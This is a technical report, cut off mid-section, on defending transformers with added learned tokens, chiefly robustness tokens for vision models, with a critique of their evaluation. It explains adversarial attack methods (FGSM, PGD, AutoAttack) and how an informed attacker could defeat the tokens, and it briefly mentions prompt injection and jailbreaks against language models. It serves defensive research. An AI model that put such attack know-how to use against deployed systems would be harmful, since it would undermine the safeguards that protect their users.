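# Robustness tokens and other added-token defences for transformers

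## Tokens, attacks and the idea of adding learned tokens

An added-token defence makes a transformer more resistant to attack by inserting a few learned vectors into the sequence it processes, without changing its weights. Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current language models and many image models, and attackers can cause them to make mistakes. Altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice can make an image model mislabel it. An instruction hidden in a web page can divert a language model from its user's request, an attack called prompt injection. The standard remedy for image models is to retrain the network on attacked inputs, which takes a lot of computing and produces a new set of weights to store, whereas added tokens amount to a few thousand numbers. Robustness tokens apply the idea to image models, and DefensiveTokens apply it to language models.

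### From an image or a text to a sequence of vectors

A transformer processes its input as a sequence of vectors, called tokens here. For text, a tokenizer splits the input into words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and a lookup table gives each piece a vector of *d* numbers. For images, a vision transformer (ViT) divides the picture into fixed-size patches, turns each patch into a vector of *d* numbers and adds information about the patch's position. A standard ViT also inserts one learned vector, the class token, and reads the final classification from it. Most image transformers therefore already have a token that does not depend on the input.

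The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has a feed-forward block, which treats every position separately, and an attention block, which is the only place where tokens influence one another. In attention, learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The output for token *i* is an average of all the values, with shares that depend on how well its query matches each key:

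$$o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_h})}$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A layer runs many such computations, or heads, side by side.

Now put one extra token into the sequence, with key $k'$ and value $v'$. The shares must still sum to one, so the newcomer takes a share $s_i$ and all the others shrink in proportion:

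$$o_i^{\text{new}}=(1-s_i)\,o_i+s_i\,v',\qquad s_i=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k'/\sqrt{d_h})}{\exp(q_i\cdot k'/\sqrt{d_h})+\sum_l \exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_h})}$$

The extra token pulls every output towards $v'$, with a strength that depends on $q_i$, and so on what token *i* contains. The same fixed vector can therefore affect clean and attacked images differently. Its effect in a single attention step is limited because the original tokens' attention weights stay in the same proportions to each other. But later layers receive altered inputs, so the effect compounds over a dozen layers or more.

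The position of an added token matters in language models because a mask stops each token from attending to later ones. An added token can only influence the tokens after it, so it usually goes at the front. In an image transformer, every token attends to every other, so the added token can go anywhere in the sequence, as long as it is inserted after position information has been added to the other tokens.

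### Adversarial examples

Suppose a classifier *f* gives image *x* its correct label *y*, and let *L* be the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. An adversarial example is *x* plus a small change δ that makes the answer wrong. The attacker looks for it by solving

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

The bound ε keeps the change small. Most image work measures the change with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, under which no pixel value may move by more than ε. A common setting is 8/255, or eight steps on the brightness scale of an ordinary image file. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the model still gets right.

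Why should such tiny changes be enough? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that needs only a dot product. A linear unit computes $w\cdot x$. If an attacker moves each of the *n* input values by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the output rises by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. The limit ε stays put as images get larger while *n* grows, so a great many invisible changes add up to one big one. Neural networks, they argued, are close enough to linear for the same trick to work on them. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), follows directly:

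$$x^{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

This attack requires one gradient computation. At ε = 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1, it made a network that was good for its time misclassify 89.4% of the attacked images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network's average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α, and after each one a projection Π brings the image back within ε of the original:

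$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t),y))\big)$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better than PGD, and that a network trained to resist PGD would also resist other such attacks.

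That holds only if the gradients are informative and the attack is set up properly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, examined one defended model whose raw output scores were so large that the gradient of the usual loss rounded to zero for almost every pixel, so PGD failed. Dividing the scores by a constant, which doesn't change the model's decisions, revealed a much lower robust accuracy.

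Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, one of them with a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's outputs. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the model's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 modified images without using gradients. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 models from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and lower by more than 10% for 13 models. They proposed it as the minimum test for a new defence, and it has become a standard one. However, it is a fixed procedure that attacks whichever model the tester gives it. If that is the backbone (the pre-trained model) without the added tokens, the attack doesn't take the tokens into account.

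Text has no equivalent of a small ε, since one word either replaces another or doesn't. Attackers of language models search over tokens instead, sometimes using gradients as a guide. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), for example, uses gradients to find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse.

### Adversarial training and its cost

The most dependable defence against small perturbations is to train on them. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, is a min-max problem over the model's weights θ:

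$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attack. The outer part is ordinary training on the images the attack has just produced, so the attacks adapt as the model changes. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried this with FGSM, cutting the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. With PGD as the inner attack, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) against an attacker with full access to it. Those scores are old, but the method has lasted. Johnson and Rim (2026) write in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* that the field has many proposed defences and almost as many demonstrations that they fail, but that adversarial training has consistently withstood adaptive attacks,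 which are designed with the defence in mind.

Adversarial training takes roughly *K* times as much computation as ordinary training, because each of the *K* steps in the inner attack needs a gradient through the whole network. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses a shortcut called free adversarial training, which replays each batch of images *K* times and gets both the weight update and the next perturbation from a single backward pass each time. Still, most developers of vision transformers skip adversarial training during pre-training, so the public models that others build on are vulnerable to attack.

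Training fewer parameters mostly doesn't reduce the time or memory needed for adversarial training by much. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) timed the alternatives for ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, on CIFAR-10 with a single consumer graphics card. Adversarial training of all the weights took 1.12 seconds per step and 6.6 GiB of memory. LoRA, which trains small matrices alongside frozen weights, needed slightly less memory (6.1 GiB) but took 1.63 seconds per step, or about 7.1 hours for 40 passes over the data, compared with 4.9 hours for training all the weights. The attack has to run through the entire network either way. *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2024) reports that learned tokens save storage, because one frozen backbone can serve a hundred tasks, but don't shorten training or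 inference. Saving time requires some other change, such as tokens that need very few training steps.

### Added tokens that had nothing to do with defence

Training a few vectors in front of a frozen model began as a way to adapt language models without storing a full copy for each task. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) started from the observation that context alone can steer a model. For example, putting "Barack" in front makes "Obama" a much more likely next word. The context does not have to be real words, so prefix tuning inserts vectors at every layer, trained by gradient descent, and later tokens attend to them as if they were text. With GPT-2, it turned data tables into sentences about as well as full fine-tuning did, while training 0.1% as many parameters. With another model, it did somewhat worse than full fine-tuning at summarizing news (35.05 against 37.25 on ROUGE-L, a measure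 of overlap with reference summaries).

Prompt tuning applies the same idea but adds vectors only at the input. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, applied it to T5, a family of Google language models. Five tokens for the 11-billion-parameter version contain 20,480 trained numbers. Prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning at that size but did worse on smaller models, so the effect of a few input vectors seems to depend on how capable the frozen model already is.

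*Visual Prompt Tuning* (Jia, Tang and colleagues, 2022) applied both variants to images. In ViT-Base, 50 tokens at the first layer add 0.04% to the model's 86 million parameters, and 50 new tokens at each of the 12 layers add 0.53%. The deep version beat full fine-tuning on 20 of 24 recognition tasks. The shallow version averaged 84.6% accuracy on fine-grained tasks such as telling bird species apart, compared with 89.1% for the deep version. Adding vectors at every layer evidently adapts a frozen network better than adding them only at the first. The survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025) covers later variants, including small networks that generate new prompt tokens for each image. This report does not count those as added tokens, because it uses the term only for vectors that stay the same for every input.

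A second line of work began with odd behaviour in unmodified models. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) wanted language models to handle endless text by keeping only the most recent tokens in memory. The models collapsed once the first tokens dropped out, and the perplexity of Llama-2-13B (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens as well brought it down to 5.40. Replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly matters. A head's attention shares must sum to one, so a head that finds nothing relevant must still put its attention somewhere. It goes to the first tokens, which all later ones can see, and these are called attention sinks. Xiao and colleagues then trained small models from scratch with a dedicated learnable sink token at the start, and that single token was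 enough to keep them stable.

Image models show something similar. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that in DINOv2, a widely used image model from Meta, about 2% of the patch tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest, mostly in blank background areas. These tokens held less information about their own patch. A simple classifier could recover their position in the image only 22.8% of the time, against 41.7% for normal patches. But they held more information about the image as a whole, and a classifier working from one such token identified aircraft types with 79.1% accuracy, against 17.1% from a normal one. Darcet and colleagues inferred that the model was using uninformative patches as scratch space, so they added register tokens for that purpose. These are learned vectors trained together with the model and discarded at the output.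 With four registers, the outliers disappeared from the patches, and scores rose slightly on tasks that need local detail, such as segmentation. Retraining may not be necessary, since *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) imitates registers by editing the activations of the neurons that create the outliers.

Sinks and registers are both connected to massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, define a massive activation as a single number in a hidden state that exceeds 100 in magnitude and is around 1,000 times the median or more. Such activations are very rare, with at most four among the roughly 40,000 numbers in one LLaMA2-7B hidden state for a short sentence. When Sun and colleagues set those four to zero, average accuracy on a group of question-answering tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Fixing them at their average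 values instead left accuracy unchanged, so they work as constants that the model stores.

Replacing every register at every layer by its average over many images also left the accuracy of the largest DINOv2 model at 87.0%, which is evidence against the idea that registers gather information about the particular image. Sun and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 with an explicit learned key and value in each attention head, the $k'$ and $v'$ of the formula above, and the model developed no massive activations. Later, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, removed massive activations by changing how the network normalises its vectors. The sinks remained, which suggests that they do not depend on massive activations. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that massive activations originate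 from a single channel in the input of one feed-forward block.

Trained transformers already rely on such constant vectors, so adding a few could plausibly be a good way to influence a model's behaviour. This is not evidence that they help against attacks. *Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) reports that DINOv2 models with registers are as vulnerable as those without, with classification accuracy falling below 1% under PGD. Tokens have to be trained specifically for robustness if they are to protect a model.

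### What the attacker knows

How well such tokens protect a model depends heavily on what the attacker can access. The weakest attacker considered here has only the public backbone, and so runs PGD against it and submits the resulting images to the defended system, hoping that they transfer. They often do, because different networks tend to share weaknesses, but the attack loses some strength. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under direct attack and 64% against transferred examples.

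An attacker who can query the defended system is in a better position. Square Attack, for example, needs only the system's outputs. The system computes those outputs with the tokens in place, so the search adapts to the tokens' effect even though the attacker never sees them.

An attacker with full knowledge has the weights and the tokens, and computes gradients with the tokens in the sequence. Eskandar and colleagues point out that the model's gradient with the tokens generally differs from its gradient without them. An attack that follows the wrong gradient may fail for that reason alone, making the defence look stronger than it is (a form of gradient obfuscation).

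Readers can't tell from the usual labels which case a paper describes. "White-box" normally means full knowledge, "black-box" means query access or less, and "grey-box" covers anything in between. But Pulfer and colleagues call their attacks white-box because the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the training data. The attacks ignore the secret tokens, so under the scheme above the attacker has only the public model.

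Security researchers assume by default that the attacker knows the defence. The rule comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Attackers can learn about a defence from leaks, former employees or the product that contains it. Johnson and Rim cite a survey of the machine learning defences presented at a single conference, most of which relied on obfuscated gradients and failed once attackers recognised this. A test against an uninformed attacker also gives only an upper bound on robustness, because a better-informed attacker can always use the same attack.

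Kerckhoffs allowed a secret key, and a defender could fairly argue that the tokens are that key. Whether this works depends on how much the tokens behave like one. With a good key, a nearly correct guess is useless. But anyone with the public backbone can repeat the optimisation that produces the tokens, and an attacker may not need the defender's exact values if similar tokens produce similar gradients. Pulfer and colleagues concede that an attacker might train such tokens, but reply that the defender can vary the number of tokens, their values and the layers where they enter. They leave open how much of this an attacker could infer.

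## Robustness tokens for image models

Pulfer and colleagues, at the University of Geneva, presented robustness tokens at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024 and posted the paper online in March 2025. Few developers can afford to pre-train a large image model, so most download a public one as a backbone and train a small task-specific part, called a head, on top of it. Attackers can download the same backbone and build adversarial examples against it. Robustness tokens are a few secret vectors that the defender adds to the input so that the defended model no longer matches the attacker's copy.

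### Why the tokens protect features

A head takes only the backbone's features as input, which in a vision transformer are the output vectors of the patches and the class token. The same features can feed separate heads for classifying the image, labelling every pixel (segmentation), estimating depth and finding similar images, so an attack on the features can damage all of these tasks at once.

In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on the small version of DINOv2 using Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs of 20 kinds of object. Without an attack, classification accuracy was 96.3% and the segmentation score was 81.4. This score, mean intersection over union, measures the overlap between predicted and true regions on a scale from 0 to 100. An attack aimed at the segmentation head cut the segmentation score to 9.2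 but left 40.6% of the images correctly classified. An attack on the patch features, which used neither head, cut classification accuracy to 0.1% and the segmentation score to 11.6. The same kind of attack on the image encoder of PaliGemma, a Google model that describes pictures in words, changed a caption about three dogs on leashes to one about a cat eating a dead mouse.

Conversely, a defender who keeps the features stable protects every head, and doesn't need labelled images to do it.

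### The objective

Let *f* be the frozen backbone, **x** the tokens of a clean image, **r** the robustness tokens and [**r**, **x**] the two joined into one sequence. Pulfer and colleagues choose **r** to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\cos\big(f([r,x]),\,f(x)\big)+\cos\big(f([r,x^{\text{adv}}]),\,f(x)\big)\Big],\qquad x^{\text{adv}}=A(f,x)$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, so the sum can't exceed 2. The target in both terms is *f*(**x**), the features of the clean image without added tokens. The left-hand term, called invariance, rewards tokens that leave clean features unchanged. The right-hand term, called adversary, rewards tokens that bring an attacked image's features back to those of the clean image. Training changes only **r** and ignores the output vectors at the robustness tokens' own positions,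 since no head uses them.

The attack *A* takes *f* and **x** as its inputs, but not **r**. It looks for images that fool the backbone without the tokens, and those images stay the same however the tokens change during training. Ordinary adversarial training would attack the current state of the defended model at every step. Applied to tokens, it would maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\cos\big(f([r,x]),f(x)\big)+\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\cos\big(f([r,x+\delta]),f(x)\big)\Big]$$

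where the inner minimisation has to search again after each change to **r**. Pulfer and colleagues call their method a form of adversarial training, but it has no such search. The tokens learn to undo attacks on the public backbone, and training never looks for an image that would fool the backbone and tokens together.

The attacked images depend only on public weights, so a developer could compute them once and reuse them to train as many different sets of tokens as needed.

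### The algorithm and its cost

The published pseudocode fits in about fifteen lines. It does the following:

1. Fill the tokens with random numbers from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.
2. Take a batch of images and run PGD on the backbone without the tokens, pushing the features of each image away from their original direction.
3. Run the backbone on the clean images without the tokens to get the target features, then on the clean and the attacked images with the tokens in place.
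4. Compute the two similarities, and adjust the tokens to increase their sum.
5. Go back to step 2 with new images.

For DINOv2, Pulfer and colleagues used ten tokens, batches of eight images and the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001. They trained for 200 steps on 1,600 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Each step needs 30 gradients for the attack and one for the tokens, so training takes 31 × 200 = 6,200 gradient computations. A single pass of adversarial training over all 1.28 million ImageNet training images, with the same attack and batch size, would need about five million. Almost all of the reduction comes from training for so few steps, since each step takes nearly as much computation as in adversarial training of the whole model.

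Ten robustness tokens add 3,840 trained parameters to the small DINOv2, which has 21 million, and 15,360 to the giant one, which has 1.1 billion. They lengthen the sequence for a 224 × 224 pixel image by about 4%.

Pulfer and colleagues set ε to 8/255, the common limit, but they also required a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of at least 40 decibels between the clean and attacked images, which is much stricter. That PSNR permits a root-mean-square pixel change of at most 1% of the full brightness range, or about 2.5 brightness steps. An attack that moved every pixel by the full eight steps would have a PSNR of about 30 decibels. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) reach roughly 40 decibels with ε = 3/255. The attacks on robustness tokens are therefore closer in strength to 3/255 than to 8/255, and a comparison with models that face the full 8/255 would overstate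 the tokens' relative robustness.

(The attack's loss also includes the squared distance between the two images, which is supposed to keep the change small. As printed, the term has the wrong sign and would reward larger changes.)

### How one fixed token can counteract an attack

A toy example helps explain how a vector that is the same for every image can repair the features of a particular one. It simplifies the model to one attention head, one query and values that are single numbers instead of vectors.

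On the clean image, two patches each have a score of 0 and a value of 1, so they share the attention equally and the output is 1. An attack on one patch changes its score to 2 and its value to −1. That patch now takes $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88%, of the attention, and the output falls to 0.12 − 0.88 = −0.76.

Now the defender adds a token with a score of 3 and a value of 1. On the attacked image the output becomes

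$$\frac{e^{3}\cdot 1+e^{0}\cdot 1+e^{2}\cdot(-1)}{e^{3}+e^{0}+e^{2}}\approx 0.48$$

The token takes 71% of the attention and the corrupted patch's share drops from 88% to 26%. On the clean image the token takes even more, 91%, but everything in the sequence has a value of 1, so the output stays at 1. The repair is partial, but the output has the right sign again. (An attacker who knew about the token could raise the corrupted patch's score from 2 to 5 and push the output back down to −0.75.)

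The example is convenient because the token's value happens to equal the correct output. If the clean patches had a value of 0.2, the same token would wrongly move the clean output from 0.2 to 0.93. In general, a token with attention share *s* and value *v′* shifts an output *o* by *s*(*v′* − *o*). The token therefore leaves the outputs for clean images nearly unchanged only if it receives little attention there or its value is close to the output. To repair attacked images, it must receive a lot of attention and have a value that moves the output toward the correct one.

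There are two ways to satisfy both demands. The attack may change the queries so that they match the token's key better than clean queries do, so the token becomes active mainly on attacked images. Or the attack may remove something that the network needs on every image, which a fixed token can put back, although it can't store the right features for each image. Pulfer and colleagues' explanation, massive activations, is of the second kind.

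### What the published tests found

Pulfer and colleagues trained tokens for eight DINOv2 models, in four sizes, each with and without registers. They then trained new heads for classification on ImageNet and for segmentation on ADE20K, a dataset of labelled scenes. The table gives results for the four models without registers, first without robustness tokens and then with them.

| | Small | Base | Large | Giant |
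|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 80.0 → 78.5 | 83.4 → 83.1 | 85.5 → 84.2 | 85.2 → 85.6 |
| Accuracy under PGD (%) | 0.0 → 31.9 | 0.0 → 50.0 | 0.3 → 62.9 | 0.3 → 63.1 |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | 0.5 → 29.5 | 0.9 → 46.4 | 1.8 → 60.1 | not reported |
| Clean segmentation score | 41.0 → 40.6 | 45.1 → 45.0 | 45.1 → 45.5 | 46.6 → 47.2 |
| Segmentation score under PGD | 2.8 → 24.6 | 3.1 → 23.4 | 4.5 → 21.2 | 4.7 → 23.3 |
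| Feature similarity under attack | 0.09 → 0.93 | 0.05 → 0.92 | 0.06 → 0.89 | 0.12 → 0.89 |

The tokens had little effect on performance on clean images. Over all eight models, accuracy fell by 0.5 points on average and the segmentation score rose by 0.2. However, each defended model had a head trained with the tokens in place, which could adapt to small shifts in the features. The results therefore apply to developers who are about to train a head, but not to those who want to add tokens beneath heads already trained on the plain backbone, even though the invariance term is meant for that case.

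Under attack, the base model recovers 60% of its clean accuracy and the giant model recovers 74%. The paper's best result is for the giant model with registers, which went from 0.9% to 69.9%. Segmentation scores recover to about half their clean level or a little more.

All of these attacks run on the backbone without the tokens, although Pulfer and colleagues call them white-box. Training and testing therefore use attacks on the same public model. The tokens still have to generalise somewhat, because they were trained on attacks on features, whereas the PGD attacks on classification and segmentation maximise the error of a head. AutoAttack differs more from the training attack, yet accuracy under it is only two to four points lower than under PGD for the three sizes in the table. With registers, the gap is wider for the small model (30.5% against 24.2%) and disappears for the large one.

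AutoAttack is a less demanding test here than its reputation suggests, though. An image that only just fools one model may not fool a slightly different one, and FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, looks for the smallest change that works. This is reasonable for measuring a model's robustness to direct attack, but it leaves little margin for the image to also fool a modified copy.

The tokens also raise feature similarity under attack on other backbones. For OpenCLIP, a family of open models that match images with captions, it rose from −0.02 to 0.86 in the base version, from 0.13 to 0.91 in the large one and from 0.10 to 0.89 in the huge one. For the base version of DeiT-III, which learns from labelled images, it rose from 0.16 to 0.74. DeiT-III was therefore more robust than OpenCLIP without the tokens but less robust with them. All figures are averages over the last 100 training batches,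 and Pulfer and colleagues do not report accuracy under attack for either family.

That matters because similarity is a poor guide to accuracy. In the DINOv2 results, the small model has the highest feature similarity (0.93) and the lowest accuracy under attack (31.9%), while the giant model has lower similarity (0.89) and almost twice the accuracy. Cosine similarity averages over hundreds of features, but a head may depend on only a few directions. So a similarity of 0.9 for OpenCLIP could correspond to quite different levels of protection.

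Pulfer and colleagues trained sets of 1, 10, 20 and 50 tokens for the four DINOv2 models without registers to find out how many the method needs. One token corrected most of the damage to the features, ten did somewhat better, and larger sets added little or nothing. All the sets converged in just under 200 steps. The results were again measured by the training objective, so the number of tokens that gives the best accuracy under attack could be different.

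### Do the tokens work by restoring massive activations?

Attacks may work by disrupting massive activations. These activations are few, transformers depend on them, and they hardly vary from one input to the next, so a fixed token could plausibly restore them. Sun and colleagues found them in the large versions of CLIP and DINOv2, but not in the large version of MAE, another pre-trained image model. Setting the two largest ones in CLIP to zero caused a significant drop in accuracy, while setting them to their average values made almost no difference. An attacker who could switch them off with a small change to the image would therefore significantly reduce the model's accuracy.

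Pulfer and colleagues looked for this in the large versions of OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and DeiT-III. For each model they took one image and its attacked version, and plotted the largest absolute value in any class or patch token at every layer. In OpenCLIP and DINOv2, the attack made the huge values much smaller. In DeiT-III it raised them slightly, mostly in the last few layers. Adding robustness tokens narrowed the gap between the clean and the attacked image in all three models. In DINOv2 the values on the attacked image returned to their normal level, while in OpenCLIP they seem to have risen above it.

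Pulfer and colleagues call the idea that attacks exploit massive activations a hypothesis in the paper's section on the subject, but a discovery in its conclusion, and they state it without qualification on their conference slides. The evidence is much weaker than the later wording implies. It consists of one image for each of three models, and one of those models shows the opposite effect. Sun and colleagues, by comparison, averaged their layer-by-layer curves for image models over 1,000 images.

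Testing more images would show whether the pattern is typical, but not whether disturbing the massive activations helps the attack succeed. An attack that scrambles an image's features will probably disturb the massive activations too, whether or not the disturbance does any harm. Training then selects tokens that restore the features, which could also restore the massive activations. Both the disturbance and the recovery would therefore occur even if massive activations had no part in the attack's success.

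Later work on image-text models supports this worry. Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Spike*, studied 25 such models and found massive activations on image tokens in ten of them. They then designed an attack to create or remove these activations. A change of 1/255 was enough in nine of the ten, and the models' answers to yes/no questions stayed the same in 93 to 100% of attempts. In one example, the ratio of the largest activation to the median rose from 204 to 19,628, but the model still answered "cheese" to a question about the picture. The finding doesn't carry over directly to DINOv2, because these activations arise in the language model that processes the image tokens, not in the image encoder. But it does show that a tiny perturbation can switch massive activations on or off without changing the model's answer.

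Several other results also suggest that massive activations are at most part of the story:

- **The size of the damage.** In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues traced the outlier tokens to a few neurons. When they set those neurons to zero in the base version of OpenCLIP, accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%. PGD takes DINOv2 below 1%. The models differ, but removing the outliers seems to do far less harm than an attack does.
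- **Small models.** Robustness tokens also work on smaller models in which researchers have not observed massive activations, as Pulfer and colleagues themselves point out. Something else must be protecting those.
- **The overshoot in OpenCLIP.** The large OpenCLIP model has a feature similarity of 0.91 with the tokens, even though its massive activations were above their normal level in the image that Pulfer and colleagues examined. Restoring the usual values can't be essential.

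Pulfer and colleagues' further reason for their idea was that massive activations are a feature of larger models, and larger models gain the most accuracy from the tokens. But this trend doesn't appear in segmentation, where the small model has the highest score under attack, and it also appears with a defence that doesn't involve tokens. Belousov and colleagues used dithering, which reduces each colour channel to a few levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. They tested it on image retrieval, with attacks that took no account of the dithering. With three levels per channel, the retrieval score under their strongest attack was 72.0 for the small DINOv2, 82.8 for the base model and 88.9 for the large one. Perhaps attacks on a large backbone transfer less well to any altered version of it.

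A direct test would intervene on the activations, as Sun and colleagues did. The first step would be to run an attacked image without the robustness tokens and reset the massive activations to their normal values at the layer where they first appear. If accuracy recovers, the attack works by changing those activations. The second step would be to add the tokens but hold the massive activations at the values the attack had produced. If the protection disappears, it depends on the tokens restoring those activations. The tools for this experiment already exist. Jiang and colleagues could move the outliers in the large DINOv2 to any patch they chose by editing 45 neurons, and in OpenCLIP they checked that the same edits to randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

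The test would be even simpler on a model with registers. In the giant DINOv2 with registers, Sun and colleagues found massive activations only in the third register. They also replaced all the registers with averages. Doing the same on attacked images would keep the massive activations constant whatever the attacker did to the image. If PGD still cut accuracy to almost nothing, massive activations could not explain that model's vulnerability.

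The plots hint at one difference between robustness tokens and registers. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), registers move attention sinks from background patches to the added tokens rather than eliminating them. If robustness tokens did the same, the massive values would vanish from the class and patch tokens. In DINOv2 the values reappear in those tokens, so robustness tokens probably don't function as registers. The plots show only one image per model, so this conclusion is also tentative.

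### Would untrained tokens do the same?

Pulfer and colleagues compare a backbone that has ten trained tokens with one that has none, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of training the tokens from the effect of adding them. Any ten extra vectors in the sequence would take some attention away from the patches and alter every later layer, and that alone might make an attack built for the original backbone fail. The obvious control is a backbone with ten untrained random tokens, but the paper doesn't report one.

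The training settings make the omission a bigger problem. The token values start with a standard deviation of 1. The Adam optimiser usually moves each value by at most about the learning rate per step, so 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 can change it by roughly 0.2. The trained tokens are therefore still mostly their random initial values.

Training may still help. Adversarial examples show that small, coordinated changes to many numbers can have a large effect, and a defender can use the same effect. Pulfer and colleagues also provide some indirect evidence in their plots of the two terms of the objective during training for OpenCLIP and DeiT-III. The invariance term stays roughly level, while the adversary term starts low and rises quickly. The tokens are random at the first step, so the start of each curve is a rough version of the missing control. These starting values suggest that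 random tokens hardly disturb clean features but repair attacked features much less than trained tokens do.

This evidence covers only feature similarity, which the DINOv2 results show is a poor indicator of accuracy. A classifier may return to the correct prediction well before the features recover, because it needs only the correct class to score highest. If an image is barely misclassified with the original backbone, a small change in its features may be enough.

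Fine-tuning can protect a model from attacks built on its public version simply by making it a poor match for that version. In their paper on task-agnostic attacks, Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 for ordinary classification, without any attacked images, and then tried attacks built on the public version. They tested on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. Accuracy under attack was 0.2% for the original backbone and 92.4% after fine-tuning all the weights. With LoRA, which alters the model much less, it was only 10.4%.

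Ten random tokens could fall anywhere between these two results, which are far apart. If they behaved like LoRA, the recovery to 50% or 60% would be due mainly to training. If they behaved more like full fine-tuning, the objective would contribute little. Tokens trained on the invariance term alone would be a useful second control. They would be as harmless to clean images as robustness tokens but would not have been trained against attacks, so any difference in accuracy would measure what the adversary term adds.

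Simple defences other than random tokens could also serve as a baseline. Belousov and colleagues tested many of them on the small DINOv2, using Pascal VOC and attacks with ε = 3/255. The table shows classification accuracy, in per cent, for some of these defences. None of the attacks is adapted to the defence.

| Change to the image | No attack | PGD | MI-FGSM | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
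| Mirroring it left to right | 94.8 | 31.5 | 6.3 | 1.2 |
| JPEG compression | 94.6 | 52.7 | 16.4 | 2.8 |
| Blur | 90.8 | 88.6 | 86.2 | 69.7 |
| Three-level dithering, then blur | 90.8 | 89.0 | 88.1 | 79.6 |

Mirroring the image raises accuracy under PGD from zero to 31.5% and barely lowers accuracy on clean images. Blurring it raises accuracy under PGD to 88.6% but lowers clean accuracy by four points, a larger drop than robustness tokens cause. These scores aren't directly comparable with those for the tokens, because telling 20 kinds of object apart is easier than telling 1,000 apart. They do show that a defence can easily recover much of the accuracy lost to PGD when the attacker ignores the defence. Belousov and colleagues did not include robustness tokens in their comparison.

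The two right-hand columns show results for attacks that transfer better between models. MI-FGSM accumulates gradients from one step to the next, so that the perturbation depends less on the particular model used to create it. SIA (structure invariant attack) averages the gradients over many copies of the image, after resizing, flipping, rotating or adding noise to different blocks of each copy. Neither attack needs any information about the defence. Under SIA, mirroring and JPEG compression give almost no protection, while blur still leaves 69.7% of the images correctly classified. Testing with PGD alone would not have revealed this difference. Pulfer and colleagues tested robustness tokens only against PGD and AutoAttack, so we don't know whether the tokens would hold up against these attacks as blur does or fail as mirroring does, even if the attacker doesn't know about them.

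## What happens when the attacker takes the tokens into account

An attacker who has the defender's tokens can attack the defended model with standard PGD, as long as the tokens are in the sequence when the attacker computes the gradient. Without them, the attacker gets the gradient of a different function, and that gradient can point the wrong way.

### Two functions, two gradients

The toy attention head from the previous section is enough to show this. Its output *o* is an average of the values $v_j$ with attention shares $a_j$. If the attacker slightly raises the score $z_j$ of patch *j*, the output changes at the rate

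$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial z_j}=a_j\,(v_j-o)$$

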